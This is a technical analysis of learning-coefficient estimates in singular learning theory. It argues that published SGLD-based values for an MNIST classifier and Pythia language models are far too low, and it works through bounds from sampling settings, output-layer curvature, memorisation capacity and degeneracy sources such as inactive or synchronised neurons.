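*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* lists work from 2026 that applies the estimator or related methods to a model somewhat larger than Pythia-6.9B. This is a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, and it has 9 billion parameters. Half of that count is 4.5 billion.

The same paper studies Pythia-1B at all 154 released checkpoints, but it measures 144 components separately (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers). It restricts weight changes to a region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, rather than letting a sampler move freely. Its results therefore describe the geometry around single components on a bracket-matching task, and adding them up would not give a λ̂ for the whole model on general text.

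The models in the table are small by current standards. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B, at nβ = 30 and with chains of only 100 steps, took about 3.5 hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor. Longer chains would take proportionally longer.

### Two readings of the low values

Lau and colleagues take the low estimates as support for the idea that trained networks are "less complex than they seem". The digit classifier has almost 1.9 million weights, but by these estimates a model with about 2,000 well-determined parameters would have the same learning coefficient. The idea fits older evidence that one can often remove many weights from a trained network, or train a much smaller network to imitate it, without losing much accuracy. The estimator's success on deep linear networks also gives the idea some support.

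Even if the estimates are accurate, "simple" here has a narrower meaning than it does in everyday use. Lau and colleagues stress that the LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model, and they give an example with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

Suppose a model computes the identity function at w = 1, where the learning coefficient λ is 1/2, and a random lookup table at w = 0, where λ is 1/16 because the loss rises only as w¹⁶. The lookup table is far harder to describe, yet it has the lower λ. Lau and colleagues consider this example contrived and suspect that λ is closer to a general measure of complexity in real neural networks, but they leave this open.

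Urdshals and colleagues take almost the opposite view of the values for Pythia. They list them among the problems of current practice, under the heading "Unrealistic values for large networks", and say that the estimates probably differ from the true values. They also mention gaps in the theory of SGLD. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* adds that it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged without known values of λ. In 2023, members of the hackathon group already believed that the chains for the digit classifier had not converged, and they did not expect the estimate to be faithful.

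Edmund Lau and Daniel Murfet co-wrote both of the papers behind these two readings, and both papers treat relative values as more reliable than absolute ones. Urdshals and colleagues still consider the Pythia estimates informative, because the estimates rise and fall with how hard the model is to compress. That supports the order of the estimates within a model, but it is also consistent with all of them being too low by a large factor.

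We find the second reading more convincing for Pythia. The model with 6.9 billion parameters predicts text much better than the one with 14 million, so we would expect it to need substantially more well-determined directions. The digit classifier is a less clear case because its task is easier and its sampling strength was about 180 times that of the Pythia runs.

A moderate error in the published estimates would have almost no effect on the share that symmetries explain. If the digit classifier's true λ were 100,000, a hundred times the estimate, symmetries would account for 0.12% of the distance from d/2 to λ instead of 0.11%. They would account for at least half of it only if the true λ were at least 929,797, which is within about 0.1% of the quotient count. In Pythia-6.9B, the true λ would have to be at least 3.39 billion, more than three million times the published estimates.

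## Whether the estimates are too low

The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss along the chain by the sampling strength nβ. So λ̂ cannot exceed nβ times the largest rise the sampler reaches, whatever the true LLC is. We can calculate this limit from the published settings.

### A ceiling on the estimate

If the sampler's noise destroys everything a network has learned, its predictions become about as good as guessing uniformly among its K possible outputs, which gives a loss of log K nats. Pythia's tokeniser has around 50,000 tokens, as Chen and Murfet note in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), so uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. A trained model's loss cannot be below zero, so the noise raises the loss by at most 10.8 nats. With nβ = 30, λ̂ is then at most 325. If we assume a more realistic trained loss of between 2 and 3.5 nats, the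 maximum falls to between 220 and 265.

The table gives the same calculation for three of the networks, with a trained loss of zero. The last column is the rise in loss the sampler would have to reach to return the quotient count.

| Model | nβ | Loss of uniform guessing | Ceiling on λ̂ | Published λ̂ | Rise needed for the quotient count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 5,450 | 2.30 nats | 12,600 | about 1,000 | 171 nats |
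| Two-layer transformer | 21.7 | 8.52 nats | 185 | below 1% of d | 76,000 nats |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 10.8 nats | 325 | hundreds | 114 million nats |

The Pythia runs could not have produced an estimate close to 3.41 billion, even if the model had no residual degeneracy. The ceiling on the estimates depends on the vocabulary, not the number of parameters, so it is the same for all nine Pythia models. This could explain why their estimates stay in the hundreds while their parameter counts grow 487-fold.

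The ceiling is not strict, because confident wrong predictions can give a network a higher loss than guessing would. An estimate of 1,000 at nβ = 30 would require the loss to rise by 33 nats on average. The very large estimate for the last Pythia-14M checkpoint may be such a case.

Even an estimate of 100 implies that the loss rises by 3.3 nats, so the sampled models typically give the correct token about 1/28 of the probability that the trained model gives it. The volume law describes weights whose loss is barely above the minimum, and these weights are far outside that range because the sampling strength, nβ, is only 30. In a Bayesian posterior, nβ equals the number of examples seen, so the sampler gives the loss only as much weight as a learner would after reading thirty tokens.

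If the sampler reached uniform guessing every time, λ̂ would equal 30 × (10.8 − L), where L is the trained loss, and would rise by 15 each time training lowered the loss by half a nat. λ̂ could therefore rise smoothly during training, as it does in most of the Pythia models, even if the estimate were at its ceiling.

Two of the three values of nβ depend on an assumed n. For the digit classifier, we assume that n is the number of training images, 60,000. If it were the batch size of 512, nβ would be 82 and the ceiling 189, well below the published estimates, so the larger n is more plausible. For the transformer, we assume that n is the batch size of 100. If it were the number of training sequences, five million, with β still at 1/log 100, the ceiling would be 9.2 million, too high to matter. But with the paper's step size of 0.001, the chain would then diverge in any direction with a curvature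 above 0.0036. With n = 100, the curvature limit is about 180, which a trained network can satisfy much more easily.

The digit classifier's estimate is about 13 times lower than the ceiling, so the ceiling does not explain it. The pull towards the trained weights and the length of the chains matter more here.

### Directions that the sampler does not resolve

If the loss rises quadratically with curvature hᵢ in each direction i, we can add up our earlier formula for a single direction. With small steps and a long chain, this gives

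$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma}$$

The true LLC of this loss is half the number of directions with positive curvature. The formula counts each of these directions as less than 1/2, so even a perfectly accurate sampler would return too low a value. A direction contributes half of what it should when its curvature is γ/(nβ), which is 0.018 for the digit classifier, 4.6 for the two-layer transformer and 10 for Pythia. Flatter directions contribute even less. With the Pythia settings, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 contributes a thousandth of what it should.

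If nearly all directions are flatter than the threshold, the formula simplifies to λ̂ ≈ nβ/(2γ) × Σhᵢ. The estimate then measures the sum of the curvatures (the trace of the Hessian) instead of counting directions. Lau and colleagues note a related similarity to an older family of flatness measures, which perturb the weights with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The resulting rise in loss is about ½σ² times the trace, and setting σ² = 1/γ and multiplying by nβ gives the simplified formula. Unlike λ, the trace changes when one rescales the neurons of a ReLU network.

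### A lower bound from the output layer

We can use the output layer to calculate how far this effect can go in a real model. The unembedding matrix turns a language model's normalised final vector x into logits. If we change this matrix in the direction of a matrix D, the second derivative of the loss is the variance of the entries of Dx under the predicted token probabilities, averaged over the data. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so this variance is zero only if Dx adds the same constant to every logit.

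If the final vectors span r dimensions, the loss therefore has positive curvature in (K − 1)r independent directions of the unembedding matrix alone. Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound on λ, so at any local minimum

$$\lambda\ge\frac{(K-1)\,r}{2}$$

LayerNorm leaves at least 4,095 of Pythia-6.9B's 4,096 dimensions available to the final vectors. If the vectors span 4,095 dimensions, λ is at least 102 million. Even if every final vector pointed in the same direction, so that r = 1, λ would be at least 25,000. An estimate in the hundreds is therefore too low at any minimum of this model.

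The resolution formula bounds the sampler's estimate for the same weights. Before sampling, Urdshals and colleagues fold the gains of each LayerNorm into the next layer, so x has a squared length of 4,096. The curvatures of the whole unembedding matrix then add up to 4,096 times the average of 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the predicted probabilities p of all tokens. This total is at most 4,096, so in the quadratic approximation, sampling these weights alone would give a λ̂ of at most 30 × 4,096/600, or about 205, whereas their true contribution to λ is 102 million.

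The next table gives the lower bound for four networks, assuming the final vectors use all the dimensions available to them. For the digit classifier, r is the number of activations in the last hidden layer (1,024) plus one for the bias.

| Model | K | r | Lower bound on λ | Quotient count | Quotient count ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 10 | 1,025 | 4,612 | 930,821 | 202 |
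| Two-layer transformer | 5,000 | 255 | 637,000 | 1.64 million | 2.6 |
| Pythia-14M | 50,000 | 127 | 3.2 million | 7.0 million | 2.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,000 | 4,095 | 102 million | 3.41 billion | 33 |

The bound changes the comparison most for the smaller language models, in which the unembedding matrix holds a large share of the weights. The quotient count of Pythia-14M is thousands of times the published estimate but at most 2.2 times the true λ. For the two-layer transformer, symmetries still account for only a small share of the distance from d/2 to λ, at least 3.1% compared with about 2% when we used the estimate.

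The digit classifier's estimate of 1,000 could be correct only if the activations of its last hidden layer, together with the constant for the bias, spanned at most 222 dimensions. That would require many neurons to be inactive or redundant.

This argument uses the exact definition of λ, in which the loss tolerance ε goes to zero. Most tokens are almost impossible in most contexts, so many of the curvatures counted here are positive but extremely small. They would be detectable only at an enormous sampling strength. They might never affect a learner with limited data, so λ̂ could still describe something useful at a coarse tolerance, though it would then be a different quantity from the LLC.

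### Short chains and preconditioning

The resolution formula applies only if the chain has run long enough to settle. The digit classifier's chains had only 400 steps of size η = 10⁻⁵. In a very flat direction, only the pull, γ = 100, limits the spread of the samples, and after T steps their variance has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−ηγT) of its final value, which is 33% here. Lau and colleagues' pseudocode averages the loss over every step of the chain, which lowers the figure to 18%.

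A short chain therefore makes the resolution coarser. For the digit classifier, the curvature at which a direction counts for half its share rises from 0.018 to 0.041 when the estimate is taken at the end of a 400-step chain, and to 0.086 when it is averaged over the whole chain.

An estimate of 1,000 could be far below the true λ. If the classifier had no residual degeneracy and all 1.86 million directions outside the symmetries had the same curvature, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, the true λ would be 930,821, but the published settings would return about 1,000. The estimate alone can't distinguish this network from one with 2,000 steep directions and no others. Real networks have a wide range of curvatures, so this example is only an illustration.

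Chain length is less of a problem for the two-layer transformer. Its step size is a hundred times larger, so even flat directions settle within a few dozen steps. In Pythia-14M, the product ηγT is 60, which is more than enough for flat directions to settle. In Pythia-6.9B it is only 0.09, and a flat direction would reach 9% of its final variance under plain SGLD. The estimates for the largest models might therefore be too low by an additional factor, which would help to hide any growth in the learning coefficient with model size.

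However, the preconditioner in the Pythia runs multiplies the step for weight i by a factor Aᵢ. This replaces η with ηAᵢ, which changes how fast the final sum is reached but not the sum itself. Weights whose recent gradients were small get larger steps, so flat directions approach their final variance faster. In Pythia-6.9B, a factor of 33 would be enough to bring them to 95% of it.

This works only if the noise variance has the same factor, Aᵢ. The formula in Lau and colleagues omits it, apparently by misprint. Omitting it would divide each direction's contribution by Aᵢ, so flat directions with large Aᵢ would contribute even less, although the chain would not diverge.

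### Temperature as resolution

The Pythia estimates change with β, although in principle the temperature cancels out. Urdshals and colleagues say that the estimates can be meaningful only up to this effect. To compare checkpoints of one model, they hypothesize that any distortion is similar throughout training. They also note that convergence theorems for SGLD assume conditions such as decreasing step sizes and long chains.

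Chen and Murfet offer a theory of what changes with the temperature. They use a singular value decomposition of the probabilities of each continuation after each context to break the statistics of text into patterns they call modes. In the simplest case, a mode is a pair of tokens that always occur together, and its singular value, which measures its strength, is the square root of the pair's probability. In real text, the extracted modes often involve punctuation, such as closing brackets. Removing the weakest modes gives a simplified data distribution.

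Their main theorem compares two SGLD chains that share the same random noise, where one uses the real data and the other the simplified data. Suppose that, everywhere the chains go, the gradients of the two population losses differ by less than A and the losses themselves by less than B. Let Q be a bound on the gradient of the loss, and M a bound on how fast the gradient changes, which is at least the largest curvature. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by at most about

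$$\frac{n\beta\,Q\,A}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M}+2\,n\beta\,B$$

Chen and Murfet consider Q < 10 reasonable, based on the gradients in a training run of two large language models. With Q = 10, γ = 300 and, for illustration, M = 5, the bound is 4A + 20B at nβ = 10 and 60A + 60B at nβ = 30. A and B must therefore be smaller to keep the bound equally small at the higher sampling strength, so the simplified data must retain more of the weak modes.

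Urdshals and colleagues conclude that the temperature works as a "resolution dial" and describe this as proven. The theorem is weaker, because it only limits how much the weak modes can affect the estimate and does not establish that a higher nβ makes them contribute.

The theorem also requires M to be below γ/(nβ), the threshold at which a direction contributes half its share in the resolution formula. For a quadratic loss, the theorem therefore applies only where every direction contributes less than half its share, which makes λ̂ less than half the true LLC. The theorem supports the view that the estimates ignore detail, but it gives no reason to trust their absolute size.

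It is uncertain whether Pythia meets this condition. M must be below 30 at nβ = 10, the value Chen and Murfet consider, and below 10 at nβ = 30. They found no measurements for large transformers, and the one they cite for a small image classifier has a largest curvature of 150. They suggest that halving nβ and doubling γ would bring the limit to the same order of magnitude as that value. These changes would also make the estimate coarser.

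The resolution formula gives a similar result more simply. Suppose a token makes up one in 10,000 tokens and two continuations are equally likely after it. Suppose also that a change u in the weights shifts the difference between their logits by cu and affects nothing else. The curvature in this direction is 10⁻⁴ × ¼ × c². For the curvature to reach the Pythia threshold of 10, c would have to be at least 632, so a change of only 0.01 in the weights would have to shift the logit difference by more than 6. Knowledge about rare tokens therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate at nβ = 30, however much of the network it occupies.

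This insensitivity may also make the method more stable. A trained language model is probably not at a minimum of its loss on all text, but Chen and Murfet suggest that it may be at a minimum of the loss on the patterns it has already learned. If the sampler responds only to those patterns, it can still give consistent estimates.

### The compression test

Urdshals and colleagues tested their estimates against a direct measurement of how coarsely a model's weights can be stored before its predictions get worse. They quantised the weights by clamping each one to a range from −m to m and rounding it to an evenly spaced grid, with m chosen to minimise the loss after rounding. For each checkpoint, they looked for the critical n_q, the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply near it. Other tolerances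 gave similar results.

The critical n_q rose with λ̂. Within each Pythia model, a straight line fitted with an R² of at least 0.98 over a range of checkpoints, after some were excluded. When the grid instead extended to the largest weight in the model, n_q still rose with λ̂, but the lines fitted less well.

Other forms of compression gave more mixed results:

- Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones became harder as λ̂ rose, except late in the training of Pythia-6.9B, where the trend flattened.
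- Checkpoints with a higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of the same size for every weight, the relation was less clear.
- Removing attention heads produced loss curves too irregular to compare with λ̂.

These tests support using λ̂ to follow changes within one model. But both λ̂ and the critical n_q rise during training, and a shared trend can produce a high R² by itself. Urdshals and colleagues find that plotting n_q against the training step gives similar curves to plotting it against λ̂. A linear fit also can't test the absolute size of the estimates, because R² would be the same if every estimate were too low by the same factor.

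Rounding error gives another reason to expect the correlation even if λ̂ is far from the LLC. Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ gives each weight an error with variance Δ²/12. If the errors are independent and the loss is quadratic, the loss rises on average by Δ²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. In the flat regime, λ̂ is proportional to the same sum, so by our calculation the critical n_q should grow as m√λ̂. A square root is hard to distinguish from a straight line over a narrow range, and m can also change between checkpoints. The compression test may therefore confirm that λ̂ measures total curvature without showing how many directions the loss depends on.

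Urdshals and colleagues do give a formula that connects λ to the number of bits per weight. A grid cell with side h has volume proportional to h^d, and the region with loss within ε of the minimum has volume proportional to ε^λ. Requiring the cell to be no larger than the region gives h^d = ε^λ at the limit. Since n_q is proportional to 1/h, the critical number of bits per weight is about

$$b^*=\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

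At ε = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, so b\* is λ/d. With λ = 500, Pythia-6.9B would need 7 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, or 500 bits for the whole model. The coarsest usable grid in the experiment has three values, −m, 0 and m, and takes two bits per weight by the paper's count.

This alone doesn't show that λ̂ is too low, because the formula also fails for a large λ. Since λ can't exceed d/2, b\* can't exceed half a bit at this tolerance. The formula is an approximation for very small ε and leaves out the constant in the volume law. That constant depends on all the curvatures and can add several bits per weight in a model with billions of weights. The region may also be long and thin, so its volume doesn't guarantee that a cubic cell fits inside it. The formula also predicts a straight line for log₂ n_q, while the published fits use n_q itself.

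### Storage capacity as a check

A different type of experiment measures how much information a network's weights can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style transformers on sequences of random tokens. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount it has memorised is the number of bits it saves in encoding the training data. This amount grows with the dataset until it reaches a plateau, which the researchers take as the model's capacity.

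The capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. It averaged 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 bits with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%. These averages come from models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, and individual results ranged from 2.86 to 4.23 bits.

Other set-ups give lower values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and found between 0.78 and 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how the line was fitted. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with synthetic facts. Capacity therefore depends on what the network has to store, but all these values are within a factor of about five of each other. In each study, capacity grows in proportion to model size.

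To turn bits into λ, we can reuse the compression formula. Describing the weights to within a loss tolerance ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, and a description can't be shorter than the information it contains. If the weights hold C bits per parameter, then

$$\lambda\gtrsim\frac{C\,d}{\log_2(1/\epsilon)}$$

For Pythia-6.9B and ε = 10⁻⁶, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter gives a λ of about 1.2 billion, and 0.8 bits per parameter gives about 280 million. Both values lie between the lower bound of 102 million from the output layer and the quotient count of 3.41 billion. Conversely, λ = 1,000 would correspond to about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, for everything the model has learned, while its capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter would be about 3 gigabytes.

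The conversion needs several assumptions, and the result is only a rough indication:

- The formula again leaves out the constant in the volume law. At ε = 0.01, a capacity of 3.6 bits would give λ = 0.54d, which is more than the maximum of d/2, so the constant clearly matters there.
- For random tokens, the best prediction on new data is a uniform guess, and memorising the training set doesn't help. The calculation makes sense only if we treat the training set as the whole data distribution.
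- Capacity is the most a network can hold, and a model trained on text may hold less. Morris and colleagues find that once a model is full, it memorises less about individual examples and begins to learn general patterns.

The last assumption would have to be very wrong for the published values to be correct. If Pythia-6.9B used only a thousandth of a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, the same calculation would still give a λ of about 1.2 million.

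The amount of data, rather than the network's capacity, limits how much the digit classifier can memorise. The labels of its 60,000 images contain at most 199,000 bits, so by this reasoning even a network that memorised every label would need a λ of only about 10,000 at ε = 10⁻⁶. This is ten times the published estimate but about a hundredth of the quotient count of 930,821. Storage capacity therefore gives no reason to expect the classifier's true λ to be near that count.

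## Degeneracy from learned structure

The digit classifier's true λ could be far below its quotient count even if the published estimate is unreliable. Weight symmetries can't explain that gap, but training can produce structures that leave more weights free to vary. Attention heads may use few of their dimensions, some neurons may never fire, and a layer's activations may occupy only a small subspace. We can calculate how much each structure lowers λ, and so how much of it a network would need to explain the gap.

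### Low-rank attention heads

Take a head with GPT-2's dimensions, a width of 768 and a head size of 64. Its query and key matrices have 98,304 weights and a symmetry of 4,096 dimensions, so their quotient count is 47,104. If the head needs only a query-key product of rank r, the pair behaves like a two-layer linear network with a narrow middle layer. Suppose the loss constrains the product fully, so that it rises quadratically whenever any entry of the product changes. For even r, Aoyagi's formula then simplifies to

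$$\lambda=\frac{1536\,r-r^2}{2}+\frac{(768-r)(64-r)}{2}-\frac{(64-r)^2}{8}$$

As before, the first term comes from the free parameters of the product and the other two from the unused dimensions.

| Rank of the product | λ of the query-key pair | Share of the quotient count |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47,104 | 100% |
| 32 | 35,712 | 76% |
| 16 | 29,920 | 64% |
| 0 | 24,064 | 51% |

A head with rank zero attends equally to every token, but its query and key weights still contribute about half their quotient count. Roughly speaking, the product of the query and key weights stays at zero only if one or the other vanishes in each of the 64 dimensions, so the loss still constrains about half of the weights.

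These are the lowest values that any minimum with the given rank can have. For rank 16, we find that a head reaches an LLC of 29,920 if both matrices have rank 40. If one matrix has full rank and the other has rank 16, the LLC is 30,208, which equals Kurumadani's upper bound for linear activations.

If the product of the head's value and output matrices is zero, the head's output is switched off. It then makes no difference which tokens the head attends to, so the query and key weights can take any value. This lowers the head's contribution from 94,208 to 24,064. The value and output matrices still contribute this amount because their product has to stay at zero.

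GPT-2's 144 heads account for 13.6 million of its quotient count of about 60 million. Even switching off all of them would lower λ by only 10.1 million, or about a sixth.

The calculation also uses exact ranks. A singular value of 0.001 counts as much towards λ as a singular value of 1, because the definition of λ takes the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero. A trained head may therefore have many small singular values and still have full rank. But λ can be lower than in the table if the data do not constrain every entry of the product.

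### Inactive, disconnected and duplicated neurons

A ReLU neuron is inactive on the data if its input is negative for every example. If the input stays below zero by some margin, small changes to the neuron's incoming weights, bias or outgoing weights do not affect the loss.

If a neuron is disconnected, meaning its outgoing weights are all zero, only its incoming weights and bias can vary freely, because the outgoing weights must stay at zero to preserve the function.

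Two neurons are duplicates if one's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's. Duplicates always fire together, and the next layer receives only a weighted sum of their outputs, so shifting outgoing weight from one neuron to the other can leave this sum unchanged. If each neuron has M outgoing weights, this gives M free directions in addition to the two rescalings.

We calculated how much one neuron of the digit classifier contributes to λ in each state, assuming that the rest of the network is in use and that the outgoing weights of two duplicate neurons are not proportional to each other.

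| State of the neuron | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 904 | 517 |
| Zero outgoing weights | 512 | 5 |
| Duplicate of a neuron in use | 392 | 512 |
| Inactive on all data | 0 | 0 |

The effect of disconnecting a neuron depends on its layer. A neuron in the first hidden layer has 1,024 outgoing weights that must stay at zero, while one in the second has only ten. Duplicating a neuron in the second layer barely lowers the learning coefficient, because only the ten outgoing weights gain any freedom to vary.

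Disconnected neurons can't explain the published estimate of 1,000. Even if all 1,024 neurons in the second layer had zero outgoing weights, so that the network computed a constant, those weights would still contribute about 5,000 to λ. Inactive neurons are the only kind in the table that can lower λ far enough.

Neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia can't be inactive in this exact sense, because their activation function, GELU, gets very close to zero for strongly negative inputs but is not zero over any range. The weights feeding a neuron that only receives such inputs may have very little effect, but they still count in the exact λ.

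### Functional dimension of ReLU networks

To see what the live neurons contribute together, we can use the functional dimension of a network, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes to its weights can change the function it computes. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, prove an upper bound on it. For a network with layer widths n₀, …, n_m, the bound is

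$$\dim_{\text{fun}}\le n_m+\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}n_i n_{i+1}$$

This is the parameter count minus one for each hidden neuron's rescaling symmetry. For the digit classifier it is 1,861,642, twice the quotient count of 930,821.

The functional dimension can vary widely within one architecture. Grigsby and colleagues describe a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, with a ReLU on the output as well. It has seven parameters, and its functional dimension is at most five. At some weights it reaches this bound, and its function has two bends, two independent slopes and an offset. At other weights, one hidden neuron has no effect on the output, and only one slope and the position of one bend can change, so the functional dimension is two.

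An inactive neuron always keeps a network below the bound. Grigsby and colleagues also show that with random weights drawn symmetrically around zero, a neuron after the first hidden layer is inactive on every possible input with probability at least 1/2^(1+w), where w is the width of the previous layer. With ten layers of width ten, the chance of having one or more such neurons is at least 5%. The guaranteed chance drops below 0.02% for twenty layers of width twenty, and it is negligible at the digit classifier's width. The guarantee covers only neurons whose incoming weights and bias are all negative, so it gives no reason to expect many inactive neurons but doesn't show that they are rare.

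Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, measured how often random networks reach the bound. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 networks with one output and an input as wide as the hidden layers. For each network, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at many random inputs and counted the linearly independent gradients. A depth of 4 means three hidden layers and an output layer.

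| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The shares follow the earlier trends with depth and width, except that the effect of width reversed slightly when the input stayed at five dimensions and only the hidden layers grew. The true shares may be higher than those in the table because a finite set of inputs can miss some directions.

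A network that falls below the bound may be only slightly below it. In architectures where many networks reached the bound, the functional dimensions clustered around values one layer width apart. At depth 4 and width 15, the bound is 690 for these networks, which have no output bias, so a shortfall of one width is about 2%.

Grigsby and colleagues list four mechanisms that can cause a shortfall:

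- A neuron is inactive on all inputs. This costs about twice the width.
- Two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active together. This frees only the weight between them.
- A later ReLU removes distinctions that earlier layers made.
- The activations of a layer lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

Grigsby and colleagues suspect the last two mechanisms because the clusters are one width apart, but they leave the question open. The last mechanism fits this spacing well because one missing dimension in a layer's activations frees one weight for each neuron in the next layer.

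These networks were untrained, and Grigsby and colleagues leave to future work how functional dimension changes during training. If the trend with width continues, a network as wide and shallow as the digit classifier would start with a functional dimension at or near the bound. Any large reduction would then have to come from training or from the limited range of the images.

### How many live neurons the estimate allows

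We can now test whether inactive neurons alone could explain the digit classifier's estimate of about 1,000. Suppose that a neurons are live in the first hidden layer and b in the second, and that all others are inactive on every image. The live neurons form a smaller ReLU network, so if they have no further degeneracy,

$$\lambda=\frac{784a+ab+10b+10}{2}$$

Two active neurons in each layer give λ = 801, and three in each give about 1,200. If only two are active in the first layer, the second can have 35, which gives λ = 999. At least 1,021 of the 1,024 neurons in the first layer would have to be inactive.

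Such a network would have to recognise ten digits from two or three neurons, each computing a weighted sum of pixels that the ReLU cuts off at zero. It could hardly fit 60,000 varied images to an error below 10⁻⁴. We therefore reject inactive neurons as the only explanation for a λ of 1,000. They could still account for a large part of the residual if the true λ is higher. For example, with 100 live neurons in each layer, λ would be 44,705, about a twentieth of the quotient count.

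### Dependent activations and gradients

A layer can use few dimensions even when all its neurons are live. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Free weights make this harder because they play no part in the computation.

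A weight matrix maps d_in activations to the inputs of d_out neurons. To first order, changing one weight changes the network's output in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies times the gradient of the output with respect to the input of the neuron that the weight feeds.

Suppose that over the whole dataset, the activation vectors span only k_in dimensions and the gradient vectors only k_out. Their products then span at most k_in·k_out dimensions. The number of directions in which the matrix can change without affecting the output to first order is therefore at least

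$$d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}-k_{\text{in}}k_{\text{out}}=(d_{\text{in}}-k_{\text{in}})\,d_{\text{out}}+k_{\text{in}}\,(d_{\text{out}}-k_{\text{out}})$$

The two terms on the right affect λ differently. The first comes from missing activation dimensions. Weights that read from a direction in which the activations are always zero can change without affecting the output, so they contribute nothing to λ. The second comes from missing gradient dimensions. These directions have no first-order effect on the output, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that higher-order effects may remain. If the loss rises as the fourth power, each direction contributes 1/4 to λ.

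The middle matrix of the digit classifier has 1,049,600 weights including biases, half of which is 524,800. If activations and gradients each spanned 100 dimensions, 947,200 directions would be free, another 92,400 would be flat to second order, and 10,000 would remain. With the other matrices fixed, the middle matrix would then contribute at most 28,100 to λ, and possibly no more than 5,000.

An estimate of 1,000 would require only about 29 dimensions at each layer. If the images, the activations of both hidden layers and the gradients at both hidden layers each spanned 29 dimensions, then at most 1,972 directions in the space of the three weight matrices could change the ten outputs. If the number of such directions reached that maximum and all other directions were flat, λ would be half of it, or 986. A layer of 1,024 neurons whose activations mostly vary in 29 directions is far more plausible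 than a layer with two live neurons.

However, a missing activation dimension lowers the exact λ only if the variance in that direction is exactly zero. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that this never happens in a real network. If so, missing activation dimensions would free no weights in the formula.

### Counting at a finite loss tolerance

To count approximate degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues change the definition in two ways. First, they replace the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the mean squared difference on the training data between the original network's outputs and its outputs after the weights are changed. The trained weights are a minimum of this loss even if training was unfinished. Its LLC is at least as high as that of the training loss, because two different functions can have the same average error.

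They also stop the loss tolerance ε from going to zero and measure the slope of the volume law at a chosen ε:

$$\lambda(\epsilon)=\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon)$$

A network's effective parameter count is twice its learning coefficient. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, the learning coefficient at loss tolerance ε, λ(ε), is about 1/4 when ε is well above 10⁻⁴ and about 1/2 when ε is well below it, because the weak quadratic term matters only at small tolerances. We calculate that the change happens near ε = c⁴, so the c^(1/4) in the paper appears to be a misprint.

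By their rule of thumb, an activation direction counts as missing if its typical size is below √ε. The sampler raised the digit classifier's loss by about 0.18 nats, and at that tolerance any direction with a typical size below about 0.4 would count as missing. A low estimate could therefore reflect activations that really are concentrated in a few directions, even if the exact λ is much higher.

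Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem. They suggest choosing it to suit the question being studied, for example by matching it to the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

### Neurons and heads that fire together

Bushnaq and colleagues describe another source of freedom in ReLU networks: synchronised neurons, which are active on exactly the same examples. On those examples, two such neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, so one can mix the two neurons and undo the mixture in the next layer. A block of s synchronised neurons gives s² free directions, of which s are the ordinary rescalings.

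If all 1,024 neurons in a layer of the digit classifier were synchronised, the block would have the same freedom as a linear layer, and λ would be lower by up to 523,776. Smaller blocks would lower λ much less. Thirty-two blocks of 32 neurons would lower it by 15,872, or 1.7% of the quotient count, and 512 pairs by 512.

These figures assume that the incoming weights within each block are linearly independent. If they aren't, Bushnaq and colleagues replace s with the number of dimensions that the neurons' inputs span, to avoid counting directions twice. For a pair of duplicates, the corrected formula gives one direction fewer than our direct count of M + 2, so it seems slightly too low.

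Attention heads have a similar freedom. If two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern on every training example, one can mix their values and undo the mixture in their output matrices. With a head size of 64, this freedom adds 8,192 directions and lowers λ by 4,096, which is less than 5% of the two heads' combined quotient count of 188,416.

These mixtures can change the output on an example that activates only one of the neurons, so they are not weight symmetries in the sense used so far. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have found every source of degeneracy, and they don't expect exact synchronisation to be common in real networks.

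### Tests of the local interaction basis

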